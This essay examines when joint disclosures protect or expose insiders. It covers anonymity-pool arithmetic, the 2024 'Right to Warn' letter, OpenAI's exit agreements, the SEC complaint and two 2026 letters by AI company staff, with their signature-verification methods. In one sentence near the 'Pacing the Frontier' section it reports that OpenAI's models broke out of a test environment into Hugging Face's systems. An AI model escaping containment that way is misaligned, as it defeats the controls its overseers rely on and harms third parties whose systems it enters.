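# Signing together: when group disclosure protects insiders and when it exposes them

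## What changes when several people sign

Whistleblowers are people inside an organisation who disclose wrongdoing or danger that outsiders would otherwise not hear about. They can act alone or make a joint disclosure, which is a warning or statement that several insiders sign together, either by name or anonymously with a description such as "Anonymous, currently OpenAI". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts one example, the "Right to Warn" letter, which thirteen current and former employees of the AI companies OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. Anyone thinking of signing one with colleagues wants to know whether the other signatures make them safer or just put more people in danger.

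The danger in signing or reporting is retaliation, which can mean dismissal, suspension, loss of pay or equity, legal action or other harm. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and found retaliation in 57 to 67% of them, with the range reflecting a few unclear cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, though Beri and Baker suspect that the lists favour people who told their stories publicly. Anonymity is much more common in everyday reporting. Littler, an employment law firm, cites a 2025 count by the hotline company NAVEX in which about 52% of US reports were anonymous.

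A lone reporter who wants to keep their identity hidden can report confidentially or anonymously. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* defines a confidential report as one in which the reporter gives their name on condition that nobody reveals it without their consent. In an anonymous report nobody learns the name, so investigators usually cannot ask follow-up questions, as Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out.

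Hiding a whistleblower's identity doesn't work very well once the content gets out. *Anonymity*, Gold's guide for journalists and their sources, explains why. More than 95% of whistleblowers first try to fix the problem internally, so management often remembers who complained. Even when nobody complained, the details tend to point to a particular job. Hiding also weakens a later retaliation lawsuit, because the employee has to show that the employer knew about the whistleblowing.

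### What the other signatures can do

Signing with others can hide who signed, make it harder to punish everyone, corroborate the claim, and show colleagues that others agree. A statement that does one of these well often does another badly.

How well an anonymous signer is hidden depends on the label, the description beside the signature, such as an employer, a job title, or current or former status. Everyone who fits the label, and so could be the signer, belongs to the signer pool. This is nearly the same as the "anonymity set" in computer science. Pfitzmann and Hansen's *Anon Terminology v0.17* defines anonymity as not being identifiable within that set of people. It also assumes an attacker who forgets nothing, so that the attacker's knowledge normally only grows, which is a fair description of an employer with server logs. A vague label makes the pool bigger but gives readers less reason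 to think that the signer knows anything.

People whose names the employer already has are safer in a group because it is harder to punish everyone. *SeCritMass* (Breuer 2024) illustrates this with an invented firm, MegaCorp, whose vindictive chief executive would fire any employee who went to the board alone. A petition with 100 signatures would name too many people to fire, and the board would have to take it seriously. But reaching 100 is difficult because the chief executive has informants and would fire the first few signers. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (Cashman 2026) uses the phrase "safety in numbers" for the general assumption that each added name makes signing safer for everyone. Cashman's reasons are that retaliation uses up managers' time, investigators and political capital, and that people in a larger group can document and publicise what happens to one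 another.

Corroboration matters because an employer can dismiss a single witness as mistaken or aggrieved, but colleagues often withhold it even when they believe the report. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models this in Britain's National Health Service as a game between a whistleblower, hospital managers and a group of colleagues. Managers uphold a report only if enough colleagues back it, but backing it means giving evidence, which exposes the witness's own conduct to scrutiny that silence would avoid. When the problem runs through a whole department, anyone who testifies faces this risk. Protecting the original reporter's job does not reduce it, and in the model such protection can bring in more reports without managers upholding a larger share of them. A joint disclosure solves part of the problem because the witnesses come forward together, though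 each still has to answer for their own conduct.

In theory, more witnesses can also mean worse evidence. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) examines how a judge should treat someone who faces several accusations. Suppose the accused committed each of two offences with probability 0.8, independently, and conviction requires a probability of 0.9. A judge who considers the charges separately acquits on both, but one who considers whether the accused committed at least one offence gets 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and convicts.

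Pooling charges seems better than judging each one separately only if the offender doesn't adapt to the rule. Pei and Strulovici show that when the punishment is heavy and there are two potential accusers, conviction ends up requiring both, so the offender commits at most one of the two offences. A witness to a real offence then has reason to think that the other witness saw nothing and will stay quiet. Because an unsupported accuser risks retaliation, accusations come to depend less on what people saw. As the number of witnesses grows, their reports taken together carry less information. Judging each charge separately avoids this. For joint disclosures, the result seems to bear mainly on statements that combine a separate grievance from each signer into a general charge, and signers who all saw the same event are in a much better position.

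Signatures also show colleagues that others agree. People may misjudge what those around them think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, or hide their own views in public, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Cashman distinguishes both from a third situation, in which people know that many colleagues agree but still will not go first. An anonymous count can correct a misjudgment if a person or system verifies that the signers work where they claim to, but it does not give anyone a named group to join.

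When a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned in September 2026, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", key staff who still worked there publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Earlier resignations with similar warnings had come without such backing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

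### How suspicion spreads over a pool

How well anonymous signers are hidden depends on the size of the signer pool (*N*), the number of named signers (*m*) and the number of anonymous signers (*a*). The employer can rule out the named signers and knows that *a* of the remaining *N* − *m* people signed. If each of them is equally likely to have signed, the chance that a particular person did is *a*/(*N* − *m*).

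That formula works for a label, but disclosing a fact can narrow the field further, because the employer can ignore the label and ask who knew the fact. This informed group is often far smaller than the signer pool, and its size then replaces N.

| Situation | Named | Anonymous | People left to suspect | Chance that each one signed | Non-signers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A label that fits 40 people | 10 | 6 | 30 | 20% | 24 |
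| A fact that 8 people know | 2 | 4 | 6 | 67% | 2 |
| The same fact, one lone anonymous reporter | 0 | 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 7 |

The lone reporter is better hidden than any of the four who signed together. The chances of everyone left to suspect always add up to a, the number of anonymous signers. With a lone reporter, a total of 1 is shared among eight people, while with four anonymous signers, a total of 4 is shared among six. So in a small pool, each extra anonymous signer makes every member noticeably more suspect, including those who refused to sign. One more would add 17 percentage points to everyone's chance in the table's small group, compared with about 3 in the pool of 40.

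Named signatures can raise or lower the figure. If one of the six anonymous signers in the pool of 40 signs by name instead, the chance for each of the others falls from 20% to 5/29, or 17%. If someone who would not otherwise have signed does so by name, the chance rises to 6/29, about 21%, because there is one fewer person to suspect.

The last column matters if an employer would rather sack everyone than let a signer escape. To be sure of catching the lone reporter, the employer has to dismiss seven innocent people, but to catch all four anonymous signers it has to dismiss only two. If everyone in the pool signs, the formula gives 100%, so nobody is hidden and the signers' only protection is what the employer would lose by punishing them all.

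Suspects are seldom equally likely to be the source. In 2017 the FBI was looking for the source of a classified intelligence report that had reached a news outlet. According to the *Affidavit in support of arrest of Reality Leigh Winner* (2017), a government audit found that six people had printed the report. If all six were equally likely, each would have a 17% chance of being the source. Nextgov's *How U.S. Law Enforcement Caught Reality Winner* (2017) describes how a further audit of their desk computers found email contact between one of them, Winner, and the outlet. The formula is best treated as the employer's starting estimate, before anyone checks the logs.

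### When the employer will punish only a few

When the employer knows the signers' names, however, adding signers can lower each person's risk. Suppose an employer will dismiss at most two people over a letter, because dismissing more would disrupt the work or look terrible. A lone signer is certain to be dismissed. If ten people sign and the employer picks two at random, each has a 20% chance of dismissal, although the group loses two jobs instead of one.

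Whether anyone signs can therefore depend on what each person expects the others to do. Suppose ten employees would each accept a dismissal risk of up to 25%, and the employer can dismiss at most two people. The risk is then acceptable only if at least eight sign. If everyone expects the others to sign, all ten do, and each faces a 20% risk. If everyone expects the others to stay silent, nobody signs, because a lone signer would certainly be dismissed. The employer and the grievance are the same in both cases. Cashman proves a general version of this result.

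The protection also weakens if signers drop out. If five of the ten publicly withdraw and the employer then leaves them alone, each remaining signer's risk doubles to 40%. Cashman suggests collecting extra names. If organisers need ten people to hold firm and think up to five may recant, they need fifteen names before they publish.

All of this assumes that the employer can punish at most two signers, but an employer may have no such limit. Cashman says that whether there is safety in numbers is an empirical question. If punishing each additional signer is as easy as punishing the first, a larger group protects nobody, and if a larger group provokes harsher treatment, signing together is worse than signing alone. Assuming that the employer picks its targets at random is also generous, since it may well go for the organisers or the people with the fewest friends.

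The risk is clearly uneven when some people sign by name and others sign anonymously. In the earlier example, eight people know a fact. If two of them sign by name and four sign anonymously, an employer who will dismiss two people will dismiss the named signers, and the anonymous four will keep their jobs. If all six had signed by name, each would have had a one in three chance of dismissal.

### Opinion and fact

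The effect of signing together depends largely on what the statement says. In July 2026, about a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). Nobody needed access to a particular file to sign it, so a signature reveals the signer's opinion but nothing about what they have seen. An anonymous signer of such a letter could be anyone who fits the description they sign under.

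Opinion is weaker in other respects. A thousand signatures prove that a thousand people are worried, but not that a company did anything in particular. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, and someone who says that a lawful product is dangerous is not reporting a violation.

Disclosing a fact that few people know provides stronger evidence but leaves a much shorter list of suspects. Employers have become good at drawing up that list. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report by The Information, OpenAI's security staff feed news articles about the company into a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack and email. The system finds the files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear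 whether it has caught anyone. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has collected sixteen recent cases of insiders at AI and technology companies who spoke anonymously through journalists, and it warns that anonymity "can be investigated, narrowed, and in some cases reversed".

The contrast shows up inside a single company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed all three of them. In it, they mention a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed, and they deny being the source of a leak.

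Adding one factual claim to a letter of opinion can identify its anonymous signers. In the letter with a pool of 40 people, ten signed by name and six anonymously, so each of the remaining thirty has a 20% chance of being an anonymous signer. But if the six add a line about a test result they have all seen, and only eight people in the company have seen it, the pool shrinks to those eight. Two of them signed by name, so the employer can tell that the other six are the anonymous signers.

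## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024

The "Right to Warn" letter grew out of a dispute over the exit papers OpenAI gave departing employees. Much of their pay came as equity, which they earned ("vested") over time and could sell only when the company arranged a sale. The papers contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Piper (2024) reported in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, that the promise lasted for life. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

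A follow-up in Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One man declined the first agreement and sought legal advice anyway. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he couldn't take part in future share sales unless he signed. For him the difference was small, since shares in a private company are worth little to someone who can never sell them.

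Signing had its own dangers. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post by the researcher Adam Scholl and others on the forum LessWrong, quotes a clause that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer. Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement when she left the company, replied that according to her lawyers all of it was probably unenforceable, but few people would want to test that in court.

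Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 without agreeing to its non-disparagement clause. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he expected to forfeit at about 85% of his family's net worth, or roughly $1.7 million to $2 million. He confirmed this publicly on 11 May, and Piper's first article followed on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the company wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them selling it. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and never would, and it released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers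 From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

The publicity also brought Kokotajlo a lawyer and some allies. By his account in Gazetteer SF, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig offered to work for free after the Vox story, when other people were also getting in touch. The Associated Press named Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021, as co-organisers. Little else about how the group formed is public. The letter had thirteen signatures by 4 June, eighteen days after Piper's first article.

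Kokotajlo took the largest known financial risk alone in April, before the letter existed. The former employees who joined him signed twelve days after OpenAI had promised in writing not to take away their vested equity. They could still worry about being excluded from share sales or sued for breach of confidentiality, but the worst of the financial threat had gone.

### The four demands

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to commit to four principles:

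1. They will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They will let current and former staff voice concerns about the technology, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
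4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

William Saunders, one of the signers, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what information each demand covers. The first covers only public information and personal opinion. The third adds internal information that would not help a competitor. His example is a company telling its staff that it doesn't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee couldn't repeat that outside the company, although it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Only the fourth covers all confidential information. For the second, he gives a hotline to a single board member who can identify the caller as an example of failure.

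The signers thought they needed these promises because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, so ordinary whistleblower law did not cover reports about them. Jacob Hilton, another signer, gave an example in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI had published a set of voluntary safety commitments called the Preparedness Framework. If a team found that it had too little time to do the work properly, its members could complain only to OpenAI, which had set the deadline.

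The fourth demand drew the most criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher still at OpenAI, wrote that it would let safety staff disclose secrets at their own discretion. He thought AI companies had tolerated, and even supported, much public worrying about catastrophe on the understanding that nobody leaked, and that the letter put this understanding at risk. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might object.

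Achiam overstated the demand somewhat. The signers accepted that people should use an internal process first, once an adequate one existed. But they didn't define "adequate", and in practice the employee would have to decide whether the process had failed. Saunders suggested a test, such as a 30-day deadline for the company to reply. Even if Achiam was wrong about the principle, his prediction about meetings matters for joint disclosure, because product staff who don't know which colleagues signed anonymously have reason to be wary of everyone who might have. People who never signed can therefore lose their colleagues' trust too.

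### The thirteen signatures

Seven people signed by name and six anonymously. Each signature gave an employer and the word "currently" or "formerly", but no team, job title or date of leaving.

| Label | Named signers | Anonymous signers | People who fit the label | Chance that a given unnamed person signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currently OpenAI | 0 | 4 | at least about 770 | about 0.5% or less |
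| Formerly OpenAI | 5 | 2 | at least about 500 | about 0.4% or less |
| Currently Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | not needed | none |
| Formerly Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 | not needed | none |

The named former employees had no jobs at their old companies to lose. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Wainwright came closest to being an exception, because AIWI dates his departure to June 2024, a few days before the letter at most. The five from OpenAI could still lose money if they held unsold equity. CNBC reported that in at least two share sales OpenAI had let former employees sell no more than $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current ones.

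Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign the letter by name while still working for one of the companies. He said publicly that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer, and that he signed partly to make clear that the letter wasn't only about OpenAI. He still works at DeepMind, where he leads a research team. This is weak evidence that current staff could safely sign by name, because he had publicly said he had no complaint against his own company.

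The four current OpenAI employees who signed anonymously had much more at stake. The incorporation documents allowed the company to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and OpenAI's promise not to use such powers was less than two weeks old. The signers also had the recent example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who lost his job in April 2024 after he sent the board a memo about weak security, acting alone and under his own name. OpenAI's stated reason was a leak, but by Aschenbrenner's account, the company told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo.

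OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and was growing, so that figure is probably low for June 2024. With four signers among 770 employees, the chance that any given employee signed is about one in 190, compared with one in 770 for a lone signer.

Some employees were more likely suspects than that figure suggests. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Someone looking for four dissenters might start with the 70 or so who hadn't signed. If all four were among them, each of the 70 would have a nearly 6% chance of being one, about eleven times higher. Aschenbrenner hadn't signed, and he says that in interviews before his dismissal the company asked about his loyalty and what he had done during the board crisis. This shortcut could easily mislead, because he also describes pressure to sign, so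 some of the 700 may have had doubts too. Still, when nearly everyone signs a statement by name, the few who don't are easy to identify, and the employer can use the list again later.

The anonymous signers listed as "formerly OpenAI" came from a smaller pool than the current employees did. Scholl and his co-authors found over 500 people who had left and might have signed exit agreements, and called their list incomplete. A company that has recently grown quickly usually has more current employees than former ones. Removing the five named signers leaves about 495 people, two of whom signed anonymously, so the chance that any one of them signed is about one in 250. This is slightly lower than for current staff because there were half as many anonymous signers.

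Former staff were easier to look up because a list of them, with many people's current employers, was already online by 1 June, three days before the letter. A journalist or a new employer could have worked through it as easily as OpenAI. But OpenAI could no longer dismiss these people or go through their current work messages.

Neither of the two has explained why they stayed anonymous, but OpenAI's uneven release of former employees from their exit agreements gave people reason to be careful. The company's email to Jeremy Schlatter, who had left years before, freed him from the non-disparagement clause but apparently not from the duty to keep the agreement secret, so he asked for permission before mentioning it. Other people received an email saying only that OpenAI did not "intend to enforce" the agreement. CNBC saw correspondence in which a former employee asked whether the company would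 ever exclude people from share sales, and he was still waiting for an answer.

The signers didn't publish how anyone had verified the six anonymous signatures. Lessig may have been able to verify them. According to thezvi, he represented Kokotajlo and ten others from OpenAI, and the letter had eleven OpenAI signatures. If these were the same eleven people, a lawyer with a duty of confidentiality knew who all six anonymous signers were. But *Larry Lessig on the Right to Warn of AI Dangers* (Frazier, Lessig and Patja, 2024) describes him as representing only some of the signers, and The New York Times counted nine OpenAI people in the group (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*). Readers mostly had to trust the seven named signers, whose reputations would have suffered if an anonymous signature had turned out to be fake.

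### What the signers left out

The thirteen listed broad risks, from deeper inequality to loss of control over autonomous AI, and wrote that companies knew far more about these than they disclosed. They did not accuse any company of a particular unsafe act. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) predicted that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed. It found one specific complaint, made outside the letter. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from an AI safety research centre at Northwestern University, objected that the former employees had written about the contracts they signed instead of warning people about the dangers.

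A possible defence of the letter is that current staff could only have signed something general. Platformer itself raised the possibility that confidentiality agreements stopped the signers from saying more. Those agreements also covered the former employees, including Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit papers but was still bound by the confidentiality terms he accepted when he joined.

When the thirteen signed, people inside OpenAI already knew of a specific case very close to the situation Hilton had described in the abstract. The company had announced its GPT-4o model in mid-May, three weeks before the letter. In July, five weeks after the letter, the Washington Post reported from its sources that OpenAI had rushed the release to meet a date set by its leaders, and that employees believed it had failed to follow its own safety testing protocol. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded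 that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Whether any of the newspaper's sources had also signed the letter is unknown.

Including that account in the letter would have made the four current signers much easier to identify. If 40 people knew enough about the testing to describe it, the chance that any one of them was a signer would have risen from about 0.5% to 10%. The general text also allowed Nanda to sign, since he said he had no accusations to make and could hardly have signed a list of them.

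The defence doesn't cover Platformer's other complaint, that the signers had surprisingly little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. Outsiders often write about that without access to any secrets, and employees could do the same while revealing little beyond an opinion, so the signers could have been more specific at little risk. Keeping the letter general also wasn't enough to make signing by name feel safe at OpenAI, since all four current employees who signed stayed anonymous even though the text contained nothing confidential.

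Leaving the Bing claim out of the letter also had a drawback. Kokotajlo, who had already resigned, made the claim under his own name, so nobody could use it to trace the four signatories still inside, but none of the other twelve vouched for it. When Microsoft denied the story, the public had only his report of what some colleagues believed, which is about what a lone whistleblower would have provided.

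### OpenAI's response and the SEC complaint

OpenAI responded without attacking the signers. Its spokeswoman said that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'* carried a fuller reply, in which OpenAI endorsed government regulation of AI and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. The hotline had already been in place since April and met part of the second demand, but the signers had also asked for a verifiably anonymous process that reached regulators and an independent organisation. Google declined to comment.

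OpenAI made the biggest change to its contracts in May, after the Vox articles, so the letter should not be credited with it. In October 2024 the company published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. AIWI's preliminary review found that the protections may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that it was unclear how separate the process was from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. Anthropic, which had used terms similar to OpenAI's in its severance agreements, announced in July 2024 that it had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

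Also in July, The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) reported on a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' law firm, sets out four alleged violations in OpenAI's agreements:

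- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements contained violations.
- Staff had to give up the financial awards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The complainants asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell current and former staff about their rights. Their lawyer said the SEC had responded, but no enforcement action has become public.

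This complaint was specific, unlike the letter, but the people behind it were still well hidden. Their evidence was the wording of standard contracts that hundreds of current and former employees had received, so disclosing it did little to identify them. They also kept their number secret. Their law firm wrote "whistleblower(s)", which could mean one client or several, although the Post referred to more than one. The signers of the June letter had told OpenAI exactly how many people to look for and how many of them still worked there. The SEC complainants had the further advantage that existing whistleblower law applied to them, because they alleged something illegal. It isn't public whether any of them had signed the letter.

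Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, cited both disclosures in a letter to Altman on 1 August. He asked for copies of the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. Saunders testified before the Senate in September, and legislators in Washington and California later took up whistleblower protection for AI workers.

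### The 2025 statements and the signers' fates

Former OpenAI staff made two more joint statements in April 2025, when the company was planning a restructuring that would end its nonprofit parent's control over the business. Twelve of them, again with Lessig as their lawyer, asked a federal judge to accept a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They argued that OpenAI was abandoning the mission that had attracted them. Less than two weeks later, nine former employees joined more than 20 other experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Five people took part in both, including Hilton and Kokotajlo from the 2024 letter.

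All nine signed the letter by name. They had left OpenAI and based their argument on its charter and announced plans, so they had no confidential source to protect. This time, OpenAI's spokesperson hinted at a motive by comparing the new structure to that of Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The organisers replied that none of the nine worked there.

AIWI has tracked the seven named signers of 2024 and records no dismissal, lawsuit or loss of equity because of the letter. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, and Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Saunders and Ziegler work at Anthropic. Wainwright joined an organisation that he has not named, and Kumar works on open-source software. Beri and Baker found much worse outcomes among well-known whistleblowers, but the comparison is favourable to the letter partly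 because six of the seven had already left their companies and the seventh had no complaint against his employer. The outcome is weak evidence about whether thirteen signatures are enough to deter a company that wants to punish someone.

There is no public record of any of the six anonymous signers being identified, coming forward, or being punished by OpenAI. For the two who had already left, this probably means nothing happened, because the company could do little to them without a lawsuit or a visible change to their equity. It is less reassuring about the four who were still employees. A manager who suspected one of them could have held back a promotion or left them out of a project without giving the real reason, and the person could not have complained publicly without revealing that they had signed.

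## Two mass letters by AI company staff in 2026

Staff at AI companies published two letters in 2026 that too many people signed for any employer to dismiss them all. OpenAI could have dismissed all four of its current employees behind the 2024 letter if it had known who they were. Google and OpenAI employees published "We Will Not Be Divided" in February, and it gathered nearly 900 signatures. "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July with 1,134 signatures on its first day, nearly all of them from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The February signers were opposing demands that their employers were still negotiating over, while many of the July signers had bosses who also signed.

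### "We Will Not Be Divided"

The February letter came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and the signers asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing those two uses.

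Signatures came in quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 200 on 27 February, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted over 450 a little later, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Almost all the early growth was at Google. Near the start, The Decoder counted 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. When the total passed 450, Google had almost 400, while OpenAI had only slightly more than before.

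About half of the 450 signed anonymously, which left roughly 225 named signers. Either group was too large for a company to punish in full without badly damaging some of its own teams. Readers could also be sure that the roughly 225 named signers were real people, even if they doubted the anonymous ones.

The letter did not keep OpenAI from making a deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach to the deal "safety theater", according to Fortune. Some Google and OpenAI employees then supported Anthropic in court with a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets people outside a case give the judge their views. They signed it by name, in a personal capacity. Such a brief carries weight partly because of who wrote it, so anonymous signatures would have been of little use.

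More than 100 Google AI employees wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to draw the same two lines. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. Writing to a sympathetic executive is probably safer than publishing a letter, but it puts less pressure on the rest of management.

### How the organisers checked the signatures

Half the signatures were anonymous, so readers needed some assurance that they came from real employees. A verifier is the person or system that checks that an anonymous signer works where the label says. Here the organisers, who came from outside both companies, took that role. Engadget reported that they had verified every signer as a current employee. The organisers said people could prove this through their work email, a Google Form, or some other proof of employment.

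Work email is the easiest proof of employment to check, because only someone with access to the mailbox can answer a message the organisers send there. But the message passes through the employer's mail system, which typically records the sender, the recipient and the time. Deleting the email from the inbox may not remove that record, and the organisers can't delete it themselves. An employer that knew the organisers' address could search for it and get a list of everyone who had verified this way. Removing the named signers from that list would leave hardly any doubt about who the anonymous ones were, even though they number only a couple of hundred in a workforce of many thousands. The FBI identified Reality Winner in much the same way.

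A Google Form can record the account a person used to sign in, which proves employment if the account belongs to the company. Responses are stored on servers run by Google, which employed almost 400 of the first 450 signers. Those employees were relying on the company they were criticising not to look at their responses. Nothing suggests that Google looked, and being caught searching its customers' forms for dissenters would harm a company much more than an open letter.

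Signers can also prove their employment without using the employer's systems, for example by sending a photo of a staff badge from a personal phone. This protects them best from the employer, but it gives the organisers a more sensitive document and is easier to forge than control of a company mailbox. In general, the evidence that is hardest to fake leaves the clearest trace at work. An anonymous signer has good reason to prove their job without their work email, while someone who signs by name loses nothing by using it.

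Only one organiser reviewed the anonymous signatures, which limited the number of people who could leak the names. But nobody checked that organiser's work, and anyone who wanted the names needed to hack, trick or subpoena only one person. If Lessig checked the anonymous signatures in 2024, those signers were better protected against a subpoena, because organisers who are not the signers' lawyers can't usually refuse a court on grounds of confidentiality.

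The organisers also promised to delete signers' personal data within 24 hours. If they did, a thief or a court order could obtain data only on people who had signed in the previous day. Signers had to trust that the deletion happened, and it did not remove the copy in the employer's mail system. Deletion also made the count less reliable, because once the record of an anonymous signature is gone, nobody can tell whether the same person signs again a week later, or signs by name after first signing anonymously. An anonymous signer who changes their mind may also struggle to show which of 225 identical entries is theirs.

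The organisers admitted that their checks had missed some errors. A few errors hardly matter in a letter of this size. Ten duplicates among 225 anonymous signatures would still leave 215. One duplicate among the six anonymous signatures of 2024 would have been much more embarrassing, because it would have removed a sixth of them.

The organisers could partly solve the problem of duplicates by replacing each email address with a scrambled version that is always the same for the same address, so repeats would match. Ordinary scrambling (a hash) isn't enough, because the employer has a list of every staff address and, if the file leaked, could scramble each one and look for matches. Mixing in a secret key prevents this for as long as the key stays secret, and the organisers could destroy the key when the letter closes. They would still see each address when it arrived, so signers would still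 have to trust them. Ring signatures, which prove that some member of a listed group signed without showing which one, avoid the need for a trusted reviewer.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this kind of development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down now.

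Most of the signatures were in place when the letter came out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives a first-day total of 1,134 and notes that Bloomberg first reported that the letter was circulating. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, found 1,324 signatures on 2 August, an increase of 17% in five days. Signatures on the February letter more than quadrupled after Axios first counted them.

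Collecting signatures before publication helps protect the first people to sign. In February, an early named signer appeared on a public list with about 200 others and could not know whether hundreds more would follow. In July, the public saw no names until there were hundreds, so nobody had to appear on a short list. But a letter going round several large companies is hard to keep quiet, as Bloomberg's report showed, and a leaked draft with thirty names would have exposed those thirty people in the way the organisers were trying to avoid.

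*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the GitHub user akrolsmir, is a copy of the full list made on the first day. It has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, who are identified only by employer. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by thezvi, reproduces rough staff numbers for three of the companies, which Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn. These numbers can be used to estimate how well the anonymous signers are hidden.

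| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Approximate staff | Chance that a given unnamed employee signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 5,567 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 10,473 | 0.6% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 10,219 (mainly Google DeepMind) | 0.7% or less |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | | |
| All others | 18 | 3 | 17% | | |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | | |

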